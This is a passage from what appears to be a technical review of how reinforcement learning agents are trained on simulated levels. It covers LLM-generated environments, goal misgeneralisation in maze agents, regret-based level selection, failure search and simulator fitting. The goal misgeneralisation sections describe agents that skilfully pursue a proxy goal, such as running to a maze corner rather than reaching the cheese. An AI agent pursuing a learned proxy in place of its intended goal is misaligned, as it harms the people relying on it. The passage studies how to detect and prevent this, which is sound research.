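Tasks that are also rare in deployment are a harder case. If a task makes up 1% of deployment, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With five samples, even a task that makes up a fifth of deployment is missing a third of the time.

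The fitted distribution can give almost no probability to a task that appears in the samples. Suppose an engineer measures the slope of 100 floors and finds 95 flat ones and five ramps of 30 degrees. Of DIVA's two families, the normal distribution fits better, with a mean of 1.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 6.5. It gives slopes of 30 degrees or more a probability below one in 100,000, although they make up 5% of the sample. The training levels would mostly have gentle slopes that don't occur in deployment. Costales and Nikolaidis mention kernel density estimation as an alternative, which adds up a small bump around every sample and so would preserve the ramps.

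DIVA also fits each feature separately, so it doesn't capture correlations between them. If ramps in deployment are usually wet, the product of the two fitted distributions makes wet ramps too rare, just as independent draws do in ordinary domain randomisation.

### Formula 1 tracks and a hybrid with replay

Costales and Nikolaidis also tested their Racing agents on 20 tracks modelled on official Formula 1 circuits. DIVA had no information about these circuits. In the instructions for their code, they tell users to save the archive from an ordinary Racing run and load it for this test, because otherwise the program would take its target values from the Formula 1 tracks.

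DIVA's agents completed significantly more of the tracks than the agents trained directly on the original test distribution, but completion rates were low for all the agents. The chart's scale is marked up to 15%, compared with 70% on the chart for the original test.

DIVA beat an agent trained on the distribution that DIVA was meant to imitate. Costales and Nikolaidis suggest that this happened because of how the search matched the total change of direction. Moving a few control points into the central region is much easier than moving all 12, so the resulting tracks have fewer but sharper corners, like the circuits that people design. If this explanation is right, the transfer was partly luck, because the same total change of direction can come from a few hairpins or from many gentle bends, and the archive's features don't distinguish between the two. On circuits full of gentle bends, training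 on tracks with fewer, sharper corners could have hurt performance.

Costales and Nikolaidis also combined DIVA with replay. In this version, DIVA+, replay uses the agent's performance to choose levels from DIVA's archive instead of from random levels. They tested it in Racing with two archives. With the archive from the main experiment, replay brought no significant improvement. The other archive used a less suitable pair of features and had less varied levels. With this archive, replay raised the completion rate significantly, making it statistically indistinguishable from that of the better archive. Choosing levels by the agent's performance can therefore make up for a somewhat poor choice of features, provided that the archive contains useful levels. The experiment covers only one environment, and Costales and Nikolaidis call it preliminary.

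### Levels that a language model writes as code

DIVA can only find levels that some setting of the generator produces. A program that writes new code for each level has more freedom. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully tested this in Craftax, the survival game from the previous section, with a method called DiCode (*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2026).

In Craftax, the usual methods choose among random seeds, which determine the terrain layout but not the rules or the agent's starting equipment. Every world has gnomes on a lower floor, so fighting them is always possible. But an agent meets them only if it survives long enough to get there, and unskilled agents seldom do. How often an agent practises such a task depends on its ability as well as on the generator, and new terrain does little to change this.

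DiCode can start the agent right in front of the problem. Its training cycle has these steps:

1. The program picks a parent level from its archive. The agent must succeed on the parent at least half the time, and on each new version made from it so far less than a quarter of the time. Among the candidates, the program favours levels with high learnability, the score from the previous section that peaks at a success rate of 50%.
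2. The language model receives a description of the parent, together with the agent's success rates on that level and in the normal game. It describes a new level in words, then writes the Python code for it. The code can change the terrain, the creatures, the starting equipment, the combat rules and the goal.
3. The agent runs briefly in the new level, and the program discards any code that fails.
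4. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, archived levels and the normal game, which always gets 20% of the simulation steps.

Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the normal game. Without the bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards for eating or gathering wood and ignore the goal. The language model would then get misleading feedback, because a level the agent hadn't attempted would look the same as one that was too hard.

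One early level supplied workbenches, extra equipment and nearby resources so the agent could practise making iron armour. When the agent did well, the model wrote a version without this help. Later levels added more monsters and then sent the agent down to the gnomes' floor.

Mitsides and colleagues trained every method for two billion steps in eight runs, and tested the agents in 1,024 unseen worlds of the normal game. The language model was Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public. DiCode reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The differences were much larger for tasks late in the game:

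| Achievement | Best alternative | DiCode |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 15% | 47% |
| Reach the gnomes' floor | 9% | 32% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 0% | 15% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 0% | 11% |
| Make a diamond sword | 3% | 6% |

The best alternative was an agent that got a new random world in every episode. Neither PLR nor sampling for learnability beat it, which fits the earlier finding that choosing among terrain layouts helps little in Craftax.

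To find out which parts of DiCode mattered, Mitsides and colleagues removed them one at a time, with five training runs for each variant:

| Variant | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal and can't change the level | 42.82 |
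| Model gets no parent level and no results from the agent | 41.12 |

When the model could choose only goals, less than a fifth of the improvement remained, even though the agent still got the bonus, so most of the benefit came from changing the levels. The last variant is the closest to domain randomisation because the language model writes levels without knowing anything about the agent. It did no better than random terrain, so a language model's general knowledge of what a game might contain was not enough, at least in this game.

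Average return can hide the loss of a rare skill. The variant with random parents had a return only 4% lower than the full method's, but its success rate was 0.6% against gnome warriors, compared with 14.7% for the full method, and 0.1% against archers, compared with 11.2%.

This is strong evidence that written levels can teach an agent tasks it would otherwise rarely practise. It is weaker evidence about unknown deployment conditions, because the agent was tested on the same game that supplied a fifth of the training steps and the feedback to the language model. The method also needs a hand-written interface and starting levels for each new domain, and it can't go beyond what the game engine supports. The step count excludes the computation used to run the large language model.

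### Different from one another, or relevant to deployment

Other recent systems also let language models design training environments, but much of the evidence on the environments' variety is about how much they differ from one another.

*SPADE* (2026) provides the clearest measurement. Its Environment Designer writes multi-turn tasks as executable programs, based on documents drawn at random from a large collection. The study measures variety as the Vendi score divided by the number of environments. The Vendi score is an effective number of different items that counts similar ones as partly the same. With the documents, the result was 0.68, so 100 environments were about as varied as 68 completely different ones. Without them, the result was 0.04, or about four out of 100, because the language model kept writing nearly the same environment.

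Training the Environment Designer did not add to this variety. A version with the documents but without that training or the system's memory scored 0.70. The training did affect difficulty. By the end, about a third of the full system's environments were at a level the agent could learn from, but this share declined or collapsed when the researchers removed components.

The choice of documents now determines how often each kind of task appears, as the parameter ranges did before. If the collection contains a thousand documents about online shopping and one about hospital records, a random draw will rarely produce a task about hospital records, however good the model is at writing code. An engineer could correct this by drawing documents in proportion to expected use, much as DIVA draws cells from its archive.

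*ReGen* (2025) generates simulations for robots and self-driving cars, and reuses a robot's learned behaviours in new scenes. About 80% of its attempts at driving scenarios and 78% of those at robot manipulation succeeded, which left 38 manipulation environments. Based on the similarity of their text descriptions, its scenarios were more varied than those of CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a standard set of driving tests, and of the other systems in the comparison. However, two scenes that differ only by a patch of ice may score as nearly identical on this measure.

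Two systems from 2026 adapt the environments to the learner. In *COvolve* (2026), one language model writes increasingly hard environments while another writes programs to solve them. The environments, which covered city driving, mazes and navigation, grew more complex and varied. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the language model in training redesigns its own generator. After each stage, it receives a summary of its behaviour, its validation failures and statistics on the environments, then proposes settings for the next stage. The researchers tested this on a grid game in which several agents must find their way. This approach could make a rare task common in a single step, but only if the validation tests include that task, because otherwise it won't appear among the failures.

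When a program draws tasks and levels independently, the resulting pairs are often impossible to solve. For example, an agent can't fetch a blue key in a maze that doesn't contain one. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) addresses this by selecting tasks and levels together, so that the pairs are solvable but still challenging.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the diversity of a collection as broad coverage, without redundancy, of tasks, states, tools and wording. It describes methods that filter out similar environments or track which categories of tools a collection already includes. These methods prevent the kind of repetition that *SPADE* reported when its documents were left out. But removing near-duplicates also evens out how often each kind of task appears, and if one kind makes up 90% of a deployment, an even collection provides far too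 little practice on it.

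## What does an agent learn when the situations that reveal the intended goal are rare?

Rare levels can affect which goal an agent pursues as well as how skilfully it acts. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse can earn nearly the full reward by running to the corner and ignoring the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in deployment, the mouse will still navigate the maze well, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) trained agents in mazes like this. With domain randomisation, the agents reliably learned to go to the cheese only if about 10% of training levels had it in a random place. Choosing levels by regret reduced the necessary share, in the best case to one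 level in 100,000.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. By contrast, a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall lacks skill. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a lack of skill, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

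An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. In the maze, the program rewards the agent only for reaching the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because pursuing it earns nearly the same reward as pursuing the cheese in training, but a very different reward elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent rewards.

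### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the problem by comparing two goals on a single level. Let *V* be the expected return under the intended goal and *Ṽ* the expected return under the proxy goal. A level ξ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\tilde V(\pi,\xi)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\xi)$$

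When the cheese is in the corner, every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so training on such a level can't discourage the mouse from pursuing the corner.

A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal has regret above *C* under the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is near the bottom right, a mouse that runs to the top-left corner and stays there earns no reward.

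The words "at least one" matter because the proxy reward in these mazes rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese is also perfect by that standard. A detour of 30 steps reduces its reward for the cheese by only about 3% at the discount used in the experiments. But if the cheese was always in the corner during training, every successful episode ended there, and the mouse never practised going anywhere afterwards.

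Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with β larger than α. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A good average permits the wrong goal

No real training run finds the policy with exactly the best average return, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a shortfall of up to ε. Assuming returns between 0 and 1, they prove in Theorem 1 that if α is at most ε, some policy within this margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than β*C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal there.

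The proof constructs such a policy. On each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy whose regret exceeds *C*. On every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition has no regret. Since regret on a distinguishing level can't exceed 1,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\mathrm{Regret}]\ \le\ \alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0\ \le\ \varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{deploy}}[\mathrm{Regret}]\ >\ \beta C$$

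A mouse that always heads for the corner gets within 0.01 of the best possible average reward if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels, but it can miss almost all of the reward in deployment if the cheese is never in the corner.

This differs from the earlier example of the two closed doors, where the policy with the best average had to fail in the rare level. The mouse sees the whole maze, including the cheese, so a single policy can do its best on every level. If α is above zero, the policy with the best average goes to the cheese on every level that training can produce, so a mouse goes to the corner instead only if optimisation was imperfect. At α = 0, even perfect optimisation doesn't ensure that the mouse goes to the cheese, because going to the corner also gives the best possible average. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar general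 result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

Theorem 1 proves that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. A cheese-seeking mouse also scores within ε of the best average. Whether training produces this mouse or one that fails depends on the network and the learning algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out of the theorem.

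### A small largest regret rules it out

Theorem 2 concerns minimax regret, the objective of minimising an agent's largest regret on any level. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any α and β.

The proof is short. Because the policy sees which level it is in, one can combine the best policies for all the individual levels into a single policy with no regret anywhere. The smallest achievable largest regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level. An average can't exceed the largest value, so

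$$\mathbb E_{\xi\sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\xi}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

This argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the designer needn't guess what the agent might learn instead of the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every distribution of levels has a maximum regret of at most ε.

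The guarantee gets weaker if the program that chooses levels doesn't quite find the worst ones, because its shortfall adds to the bound. It also weakens if the agent can't see which level it is in. With the two closed doors, no policy can get its maximum regret below 0.5. If only level A occurs in deployment, the guarantee allows a regret of 0.5 + ε, although a robot that always went left would have none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, described earlier, could address this.

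Both theorems use a margin ε, but the same value is much harder to achieve in the second. A mouse can get within 0.01 of the best average while failing on 1% of levels, but to bring its largest regret down to 0.01, it has to do well in every maze the generator can build. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees a good result from training that may not be achievable, and only experiments can show how close existing methods come.

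### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed:

| World | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
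| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach the dish, and reaching it ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Collecting every key as soon as possible is close to the best strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests. Levels in this world can be divided only approximately into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones, because the best order of collection depends on the layout.

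The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added 0 and 1 as baselines. They compared domain randomisation with two UED methods: robust PLR, which replays levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran each UED method with two estimates of regret. The realistic estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its latest average return there. The exact estimate replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculates by finding shortest paths. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

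Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers trained eight agents per setting and tested each on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. A few of these levels are impossible because walls cut off the cheese.

A low score on these levels could also come from a lack of skill, but the low-scoring agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored highly by the proxy goal because they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

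### Sixteen thousand counterexamples were too few

In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with domain randomisation at α = 1% learned to seek the corner despite seeing about 16,000 levels with the cheese in a random place. Each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps, so 200 million steps include about 6,100 rounds and 1.6 million levels. Only 8% of rounds had no level with the cheese in a random place, so a lack of examples doesn't explain domain randomisation's failures. They more plausibly happened because the mistake lowered the average return by at most 1%, which gave the optimiser only a weak signal to correct it.

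The researchers continued training in Cheese on a Dish, with three runs per setting. At α = 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps didn't bring it to the level that most of the UED methods had reached within 200 million. The UED methods took about twice as much computing time as domain randomisation in the main comparison, but that extra time doesn't explain their advantage at these lower values.

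The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish also depends on how the researchers presented the maze to the network. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each showing the position of one kind of object. The researchers showed the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish more prominent and the failure clearer. With one dish grid, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made domain randomisation considerably more prone to failure, while the UED methods performed about as well as before.

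### Regret-based selection finds the rare levels

In almost every setting, the UED methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate produced cheese-seeking agents at α = 1%, and some did at lower values. Robust PLR with the realistic estimate was the least robust combination overall. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust and worked well in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

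At that lowest value, ACCEL would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire run in the cheese worlds. It makes up for this by editing levels. The edits change walls or the mouse's starting position but leave the cheese where it is, so one level with the cheese away from the corner can produce many more distinguishing levels.

The result depends on knowing the exact regret, which requires a program that can already solve the task. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the mouse wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one of the three chests on a level. Its highest and latest returns are then both about 1, so the estimated regret is about 0, although the true regret is close to 2. ACCEL therefore treats the level as mastered and gives it low priority for replay. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's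 greater flexibility hurt it here because it let biased estimates distort the choice of levels further. Mead and colleagues later found a similar weakness in other regret estimates in the locked-door mazes described earlier.

Agents trained on levels chosen by their lowest return instead of their regret didn't become competent even on ordinary levels. With most training distributions, about 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were impossible, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator.

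No method came close to the full guarantee of Theorem 2. The researchers tested one trained agent per setting in Cheese in the Corner, using the same maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more of these places, but some agents failed when it was on particular squares. An agent that fails on even one square has a large maximum regret, even if it does well on average.

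### CoinRun and the missing threshold

An earlier experiment suggested that agents might learn the intended goal even if only a small share of training levels reveal it. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. But when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and higher shares helped further.

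Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% prevented the failure, while Langosco and colleagues write only that it "greatly improved" the result. They tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so a smaller share might also have helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including where it had never seen one.

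The intended goal was harder to learn in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper-right corner, and the agent kept using the location as a proxy until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a square around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomisation did poorly in the full maze whatever the size of the square, whereas agents trained with the UED methods sometimes succeeded.

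These results give no reason to expect a single safe percentage of distinguishing levels. The share needed depends on how much reward the proxy loses on each one. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still hits it sometimes while running right, but a mouse waiting in the corner never reaches cheese in the opposite corner. The share also depends on how long training lasts and, as the copies of the dish show, on how easily the network learns the proxy.

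Some of these influences are hard to foresee. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Screens produce yellow by mixing red and green, and the researchers concluded that each agent had learned to detect the goal mainly through one of these colour channels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one remained highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so testing a few training runs could easily miss such an agent.

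The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one coloured shape, then trained copies to seek another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This suggests that a mouse with an established habit of running to the corner may need more distinguishing levels than one that sees them from the start, although Brown and Young studied objects rather than places.

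### Simple goals tend to come first

No independent group seems to have repeated the three-world experiments by December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original. The researchers used a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls and placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels. They trained 14 or 15 agents for each combination of α and discount factor.

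Even with so many distinguishing levels, the agents typically started with a simple policy of moving up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then spent a long period heading for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. They began to go straight to the cheese only later, and fairly suddenly. In some settings with a high discount factor, they skipped the middle stage.

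Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory of an idealised learner that trades regret against complexity. After *n* episodes, this learner favours the policy with the lowest value of roughly

$$n\,G+\lambda\log n$$

where *G* is the policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity, based on how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce it. A simple policy with some regret can win at first, but the regret term grows faster than the complexity term. The learner switches from the corner to the cheese when

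$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{cheese}}-\lambda_{\text{corner}}}{G_{\text{corner}}-G_{\text{cheese}}}$$

If the corner policy loses an average of ℓ on each distinguishing level and the cheese policy loses nothing, the denominator is αℓ, so the switch happens later when distinguishing levels are rarer. The measured complexities of the last two stages differed by about 200. With that difference and ℓ = 1, the switch takes about 20,000 episodes at α = 10%, 250,000 at 1% and 3 million at 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in α requires about 12 times as much training.

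The absolute numbers don't carry over to other worlds. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, domain randomisation still failed at α = 1% after 1.6 million levels. It is also unclear how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner. But the theory explains why longer training can lower the threshold, and why the amount of training required grows quickly as the threshold falls.

### Wrong rewards and missing levels

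The positive results require the reward to be correct on the levels that the designer has thought about least. This is easy in a grid world, where a line of code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In other environments, the reward may be wrong in unusual situations, and choosing levels by regret could then reinforce the error. Suppose the program rewards the mouse for touching anything yellow, and a few levels contain a yellow sponge but no cheese. A mouse that ignores the sponge has high regret under this reward, so the program replays those levels until the mouse learns to seek sponges.

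The worlds are also small, and the agent sees all of each one. Nobody has shown that the same methods work when a robot sees only part of its surroundings, or when the difference between two goals is less obvious than the position of a piece of cheese.

If α is exactly 0, the generator never produces a level that reveals the intended goal, so replay has none to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried four kinds of edits in ACCEL, and only one prevented the failure in this case. Regardless of what the generator produced, it moved the cheese to a random square in every edited copy or, in levels with keys and chests, randomly made one of the two scarce. This works only if the designer has already allowed for the cheese to move.

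*CoinRun* (2023) describes a different approach. After ordinary training with the coin at the right-hand end, an agent continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there. It generalised to the intended goal, but this required access to those levels.

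## How can missing coverage be found and repaired before deployment?

Engineers usually test a trained agent on fresh levels from the training generator, so a task that was rare in training is just as rare in the test. To find missing coverage, they have to compare training levels with deployment data, test each kind of level separately, or deliberately search for failures. Recordings from the real system can then help correct the training distribution, but they can also make it too narrow.

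### A score of 99.9%

Suppose an agent fails on every level in one region, such as a heavy, weak robot on a slippery floor, and succeeds everywhere else. If the region makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, the agent's expected score on random levels from that distribution is 99.9%. A test of 1,000 such levels has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including none from the region, in which case the agent gets a perfect score.

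Now suppose that the same region makes up half of deployment. Let *d*_r be the share of region *r* in deployment and *S*_r the agent's success rate there. The score in deployment is

$$\sum_r d_r\,S_r = 0.5\times 100\%+0.5\times 0\% = 50\%$$

This calculation requires a reliable success rate for each region, which 1,000 random tests can't provide. To represent deployment, each test in the rare region would have to count 500 times (0.5 divided by 0.001). The estimated failure rate would be 0% if no test fell in the region (37% probability), 50% if one did (37%), 100% if two did (18%) and above 100% if three or more did (8%).

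It is better to test each region separately and report each result. If a program can recognise the region from a level's parameters, it can draw levels until it has enough from the region and discard the rest without running the agent on them. If the agent passes all 30 tests in a region, its failure rate there could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 passes in a row. The regions also have to be narrow. If "slippery" means a friction between 0.1 and 0.4, but the robot will work at 0.1, a good average over the region is weak evidence that it will succeed there.

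### Comparing training levels with deployment data

An engineer can look for gaps in coverage before training anything:

1. Choose features that matter for the task and can be measured both in deployment and on a simulated level, such as the load and whether the floor is wet.
2. Measure them in a sample of deployment cases.
3. Draw many levels from the generator and measure the same features. This is cheap, because no agent has to run.
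4. Divide the range of feature values into cells, and compare each cell's share of the two samples.

Suppose 30 of 200 deployment records show a heavy load on a wet floor, but only 100 of 100,000 generated levels do. The shares are 15% and 0.1%, so the combination is 150 times as common in deployment as in training. Checking only whether each combination appears in training would miss this, because a single level is enough to count as coverage. Combinations that never appear are still worth finding, since their absence suggests that the generator may not be able to produce them.

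Separate histograms for load and floor could also miss the problem, because each feature may look well covered when the combination is rare. Checking every combination is impractical, since six features with ten intervals each give a million cells and 200 records can fill at most 200 of them, so the engineer has to decide which combinations matter. A small sample can also miss a condition entirely, and one that appears in none of 200 records could still make up 1.5% of deployment.

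Hand-designed levels can reveal gaps in features that nobody thought to measure. Someone who knows the job builds a few levels that require a particular skill, without using the generator. The key mazes of Mead and colleagues worked this way, and they exposed agents that did well only in ordinary mazes. Similarly, a maze with the cheese far from the corner can expose an agent that has learned the proxy goal of reaching the corner. A few such levels can expose a failure, but they can't show how often it will happen. Engineers have to keep these levels out of training and tuning, or they may end up with an agent that does well only on those levels.

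### Searching for failures

Separate tests work only for regions that somebody has identified. To find others, a program can search for levels on which the agent fails, but random search is slow when the agent is good. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged Go2 robot whose policy fails in about 0.036% of episodes. Finding one failure takes about 2,800 simulated episodes on average, and finding 100 takes about 280,000.

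Rare-event simulation, as in Feng and colleagues' tests of self-driving cars, makes failures more common and usually corrects for this by importance sampling. The program draws *N* levels from a distribution *Q* that favours likely failures and estimates the failure probability as

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1_{\text{fail}}(\xi_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(\xi_i)}{Q(\xi_i)}$$

where 𝟙_fail is 1 if the agent fails on the level and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the level's weight.

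Suppose *Q* draws half of its levels from the region where the agent always fails. If that region makes up 0.1% of deployment, each failure gets a weight of 0.002, and 1,000 tests give an estimate of about 0.1% with a standard error 3% as large as the estimate. With plain random tests, the standard error would be as large as the estimate. If the region makes up half of deployment, the weights are 1 and the same tests give an estimate of 50%. The result therefore depends on using the right *P*_deploy. If the region makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, an engineer who uses that distribution as *P*_deploy will get 0.1% however good the search is.

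The ideal *Q* would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability in deployment. But *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out that finding this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability. Adaptive methods start with a rough choice and improve it as they find failures. If *Q* rarely draws a certain kind of failure, most tests will miss it, and the few that find it will get very large weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights with a "defensive mixture", which always draws a share of the tests from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

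A program can also interfere during an episode, for example by controlling another car. The weight is then the product of the ratios from every step. Even if each ratio is only 1.1, the weight reaches about 13,800 after 100 steps.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a method of this kind on a simulated car turning left across another vehicle's path. The probability of a crash was 1.70 in a million. The program learned to control the other vehicle so that 75% of episodes ended in a crash, typically by making it accelerate early and then drive normally. The estimate of the crash probability settled after about 1,000 episodes. Plain random testing would need 1,762,193 episodes to have a 95% chance of producing a crash.

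The estimate was rough, though. Over five runs, it averaged 2.78 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.88, which is larger than the true probability. That may be enough to tell this car from one that crashes once in a thousand turns, but not to compare two similar cars. Another method in the study caused crashes even more often, yet its estimate of their probability was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on some kinds of crash and missed others. A search can therefore find many failures and still miss some kinds, but the engineer can examine each failure level it finds and add it to training.

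### Fitting the simulator to recordings

If the missing feature is known, the engineer can change the generator, reweight its levels or search for suitable ones, as DIVA does. But deployment records don't usually list joint damping or floor friction, so the engineer has to infer them from how the real system moves.

System identification, the traditional approach, searches for the single set of simulator parameters that best reproduces a recorded motion. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) describes several methods that search for a distribution of parameters instead. SimOpt (2019) repeatedly trains a policy, runs it on the real robot and adjusts the distribution to make simulated and real motion more alike. BayesSim (2019) trains a network on simulated trajectories to infer the parameters behind a real one. DROID (2021) uses one recorded human demonstration and minimises the squared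 difference between real and simulated motion.

DROID's distribution shrinks almost to a point. If *J*(ξ) is the squared error with parameters ξ, then for any distribution

$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J(\xi)\big]\ \ge\ \min_{\xi}J(\xi)$$

An average can't be lower than the smallest value, so the error is lowest when all the probability is on the best single setting. Tiboni worked on DROPO before DORAEMON, the method for widening ranges described earlier. DROPO avoids the collapse by maximising the probability of the recorded motion:

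1. Someone guides the robot by hand or runs an existing safe policy, and records the states and actions.
2. The program draws *K* sets of parameters from a normal distribution with an initial mean and spread for each parameter.
3. For each recorded state, it puts the simulator in that state, repeats the next λ recorded actions with each set of parameters and notes where the simulated robot ends up.
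4. It calculates the mean *s̄* and covariance Σ of these end states and adds a small allowance for sensor noise to Σ. The real end state *s* then gets the score

$$\ell=-\tfrac12\Big[\ln\det\Sigma+(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)\Big]$$

5. It adds up the scores, changes the means and spreads to raise the total, and repeats from step 2.
6. A policy trains in simulation on the final distribution.

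The first term in the brackets penalises unnecessary spread, and the second penalises a distribution too narrow to explain the real end state. If the noise allowance is too small, the program widens the distribution of physical parameters to explain sensor errors, and if it is too large, the distribution shrinks to a point, as with DROID.

Tiboni and colleagues tested DROPO on a simulated one-legged robot whose torso was 1 kilogram too light in the training simulator. No values for the other three masses could reproduce the recorded motion exactly, so DROPO sampled those masses from wider distributions. The resulting policies did almost as well as one trained on the correct robot, while policies trained using DROID and BayesSim did much worse.

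A single 13-second recording was enough for a physical robot arm to learn to push an unevenly weighted box to within 2 centimetres of a target in its best attempts. DROPO did better on this task than DROID, BayesSim and uniform ranges. But its fitted distribution also had almost no spread, with a mass of 1.065 kilograms and a standard deviation of about a tenth of a gram. DROPO therefore probably beat DROID on hardware because its central values were better, not because it randomised more. In a simulated version of the task, where the box's properties varied, even uniform ranges beat DROID.

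### What the theory guarantees

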